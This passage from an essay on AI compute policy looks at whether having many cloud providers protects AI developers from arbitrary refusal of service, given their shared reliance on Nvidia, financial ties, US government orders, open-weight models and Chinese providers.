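| 3 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| 50 | Almost zero | 2.0% |

Having a few independent providers removes nearly all the danger from one company's bad judgement, and going from five to fifty reduces that danger almost no further. The risk that providers share stays the same however many there are. If these invented numbers are roughly right, protecting customers from arbitrary refusal does not require the very large number of providers that would make safety rules hard to enforce.

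Companies may also copy each other. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump. Google and Apple removed Parler's app from their stores in the same few days, and a federal judge declined to order Amazon to host Parler again. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with a small hosting company. This case is an argument for having many providers, but a small host that can run a social network could not supply 43,000 H100s.

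New cloud companies, or neoclouds, mostly depend on Nvidia for their chips. Nvidia now asks neoclouds who their customers are, so it could press hundreds of formally independent providers to drop a customer it disapproved of. Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips offer a partial alternative, but both companies are hyperscalers, and TSMC makes most of their chips, as it does Nvidia's.

The companies also depend on each other financially. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. A neocloud in that position might hesitate to take on a developer that its largest customer had just refused, even if nobody asked it to refuse. All three hyperscalers have stakes in Anthropic, so a rival of Anthropic that distrusted one of them for that reason would have the same objection to the other two.

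The United States government is the hardest of these shared dependencies to avoid. Most of the largest providers are American and must obey its orders wherever their data centers are. It can also influence foreign providers by restricting their future supply of chips, as it does in the November 2026 rule. A developer that could choose among fifty American neoclouds would still have options if Microsoft refused to serve it, but not if the Commerce Department ordered all of them to refuse. Public computing capacity has a similar limit, because the government that owns a data center can also refuse service there.

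Control over chip supply, however, takes effect more slowly than control over a cloud account. Microsoft could disable a subscription in minutes. Nvidia can refuse to sell a provider more chips, but without a remote off switch it cannot disable the ones the provider already owns, which may remain useful for years. A foreign cloud company with a data center full of chips therefore gives its customers independence for a time, provided its own government does not interfere.

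Models with published weights give users more lasting independence. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. If Anthropic had published Fable 5, the June order could not have withdrawn it. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so many more providers could host it. But nobody could recall a published model if it turned out to be dangerous.

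Cloud providers would disperse the power to stop a large training run only if they used different chips and answered to different governments. Alibaba and Huawei already offer an alternative, because they can use Chinese chips and do not answer to the US government. A developer that the United States had treated unfairly could turn to them, but so could one that it had stopped for good reason, unless the Chinese government also refused.
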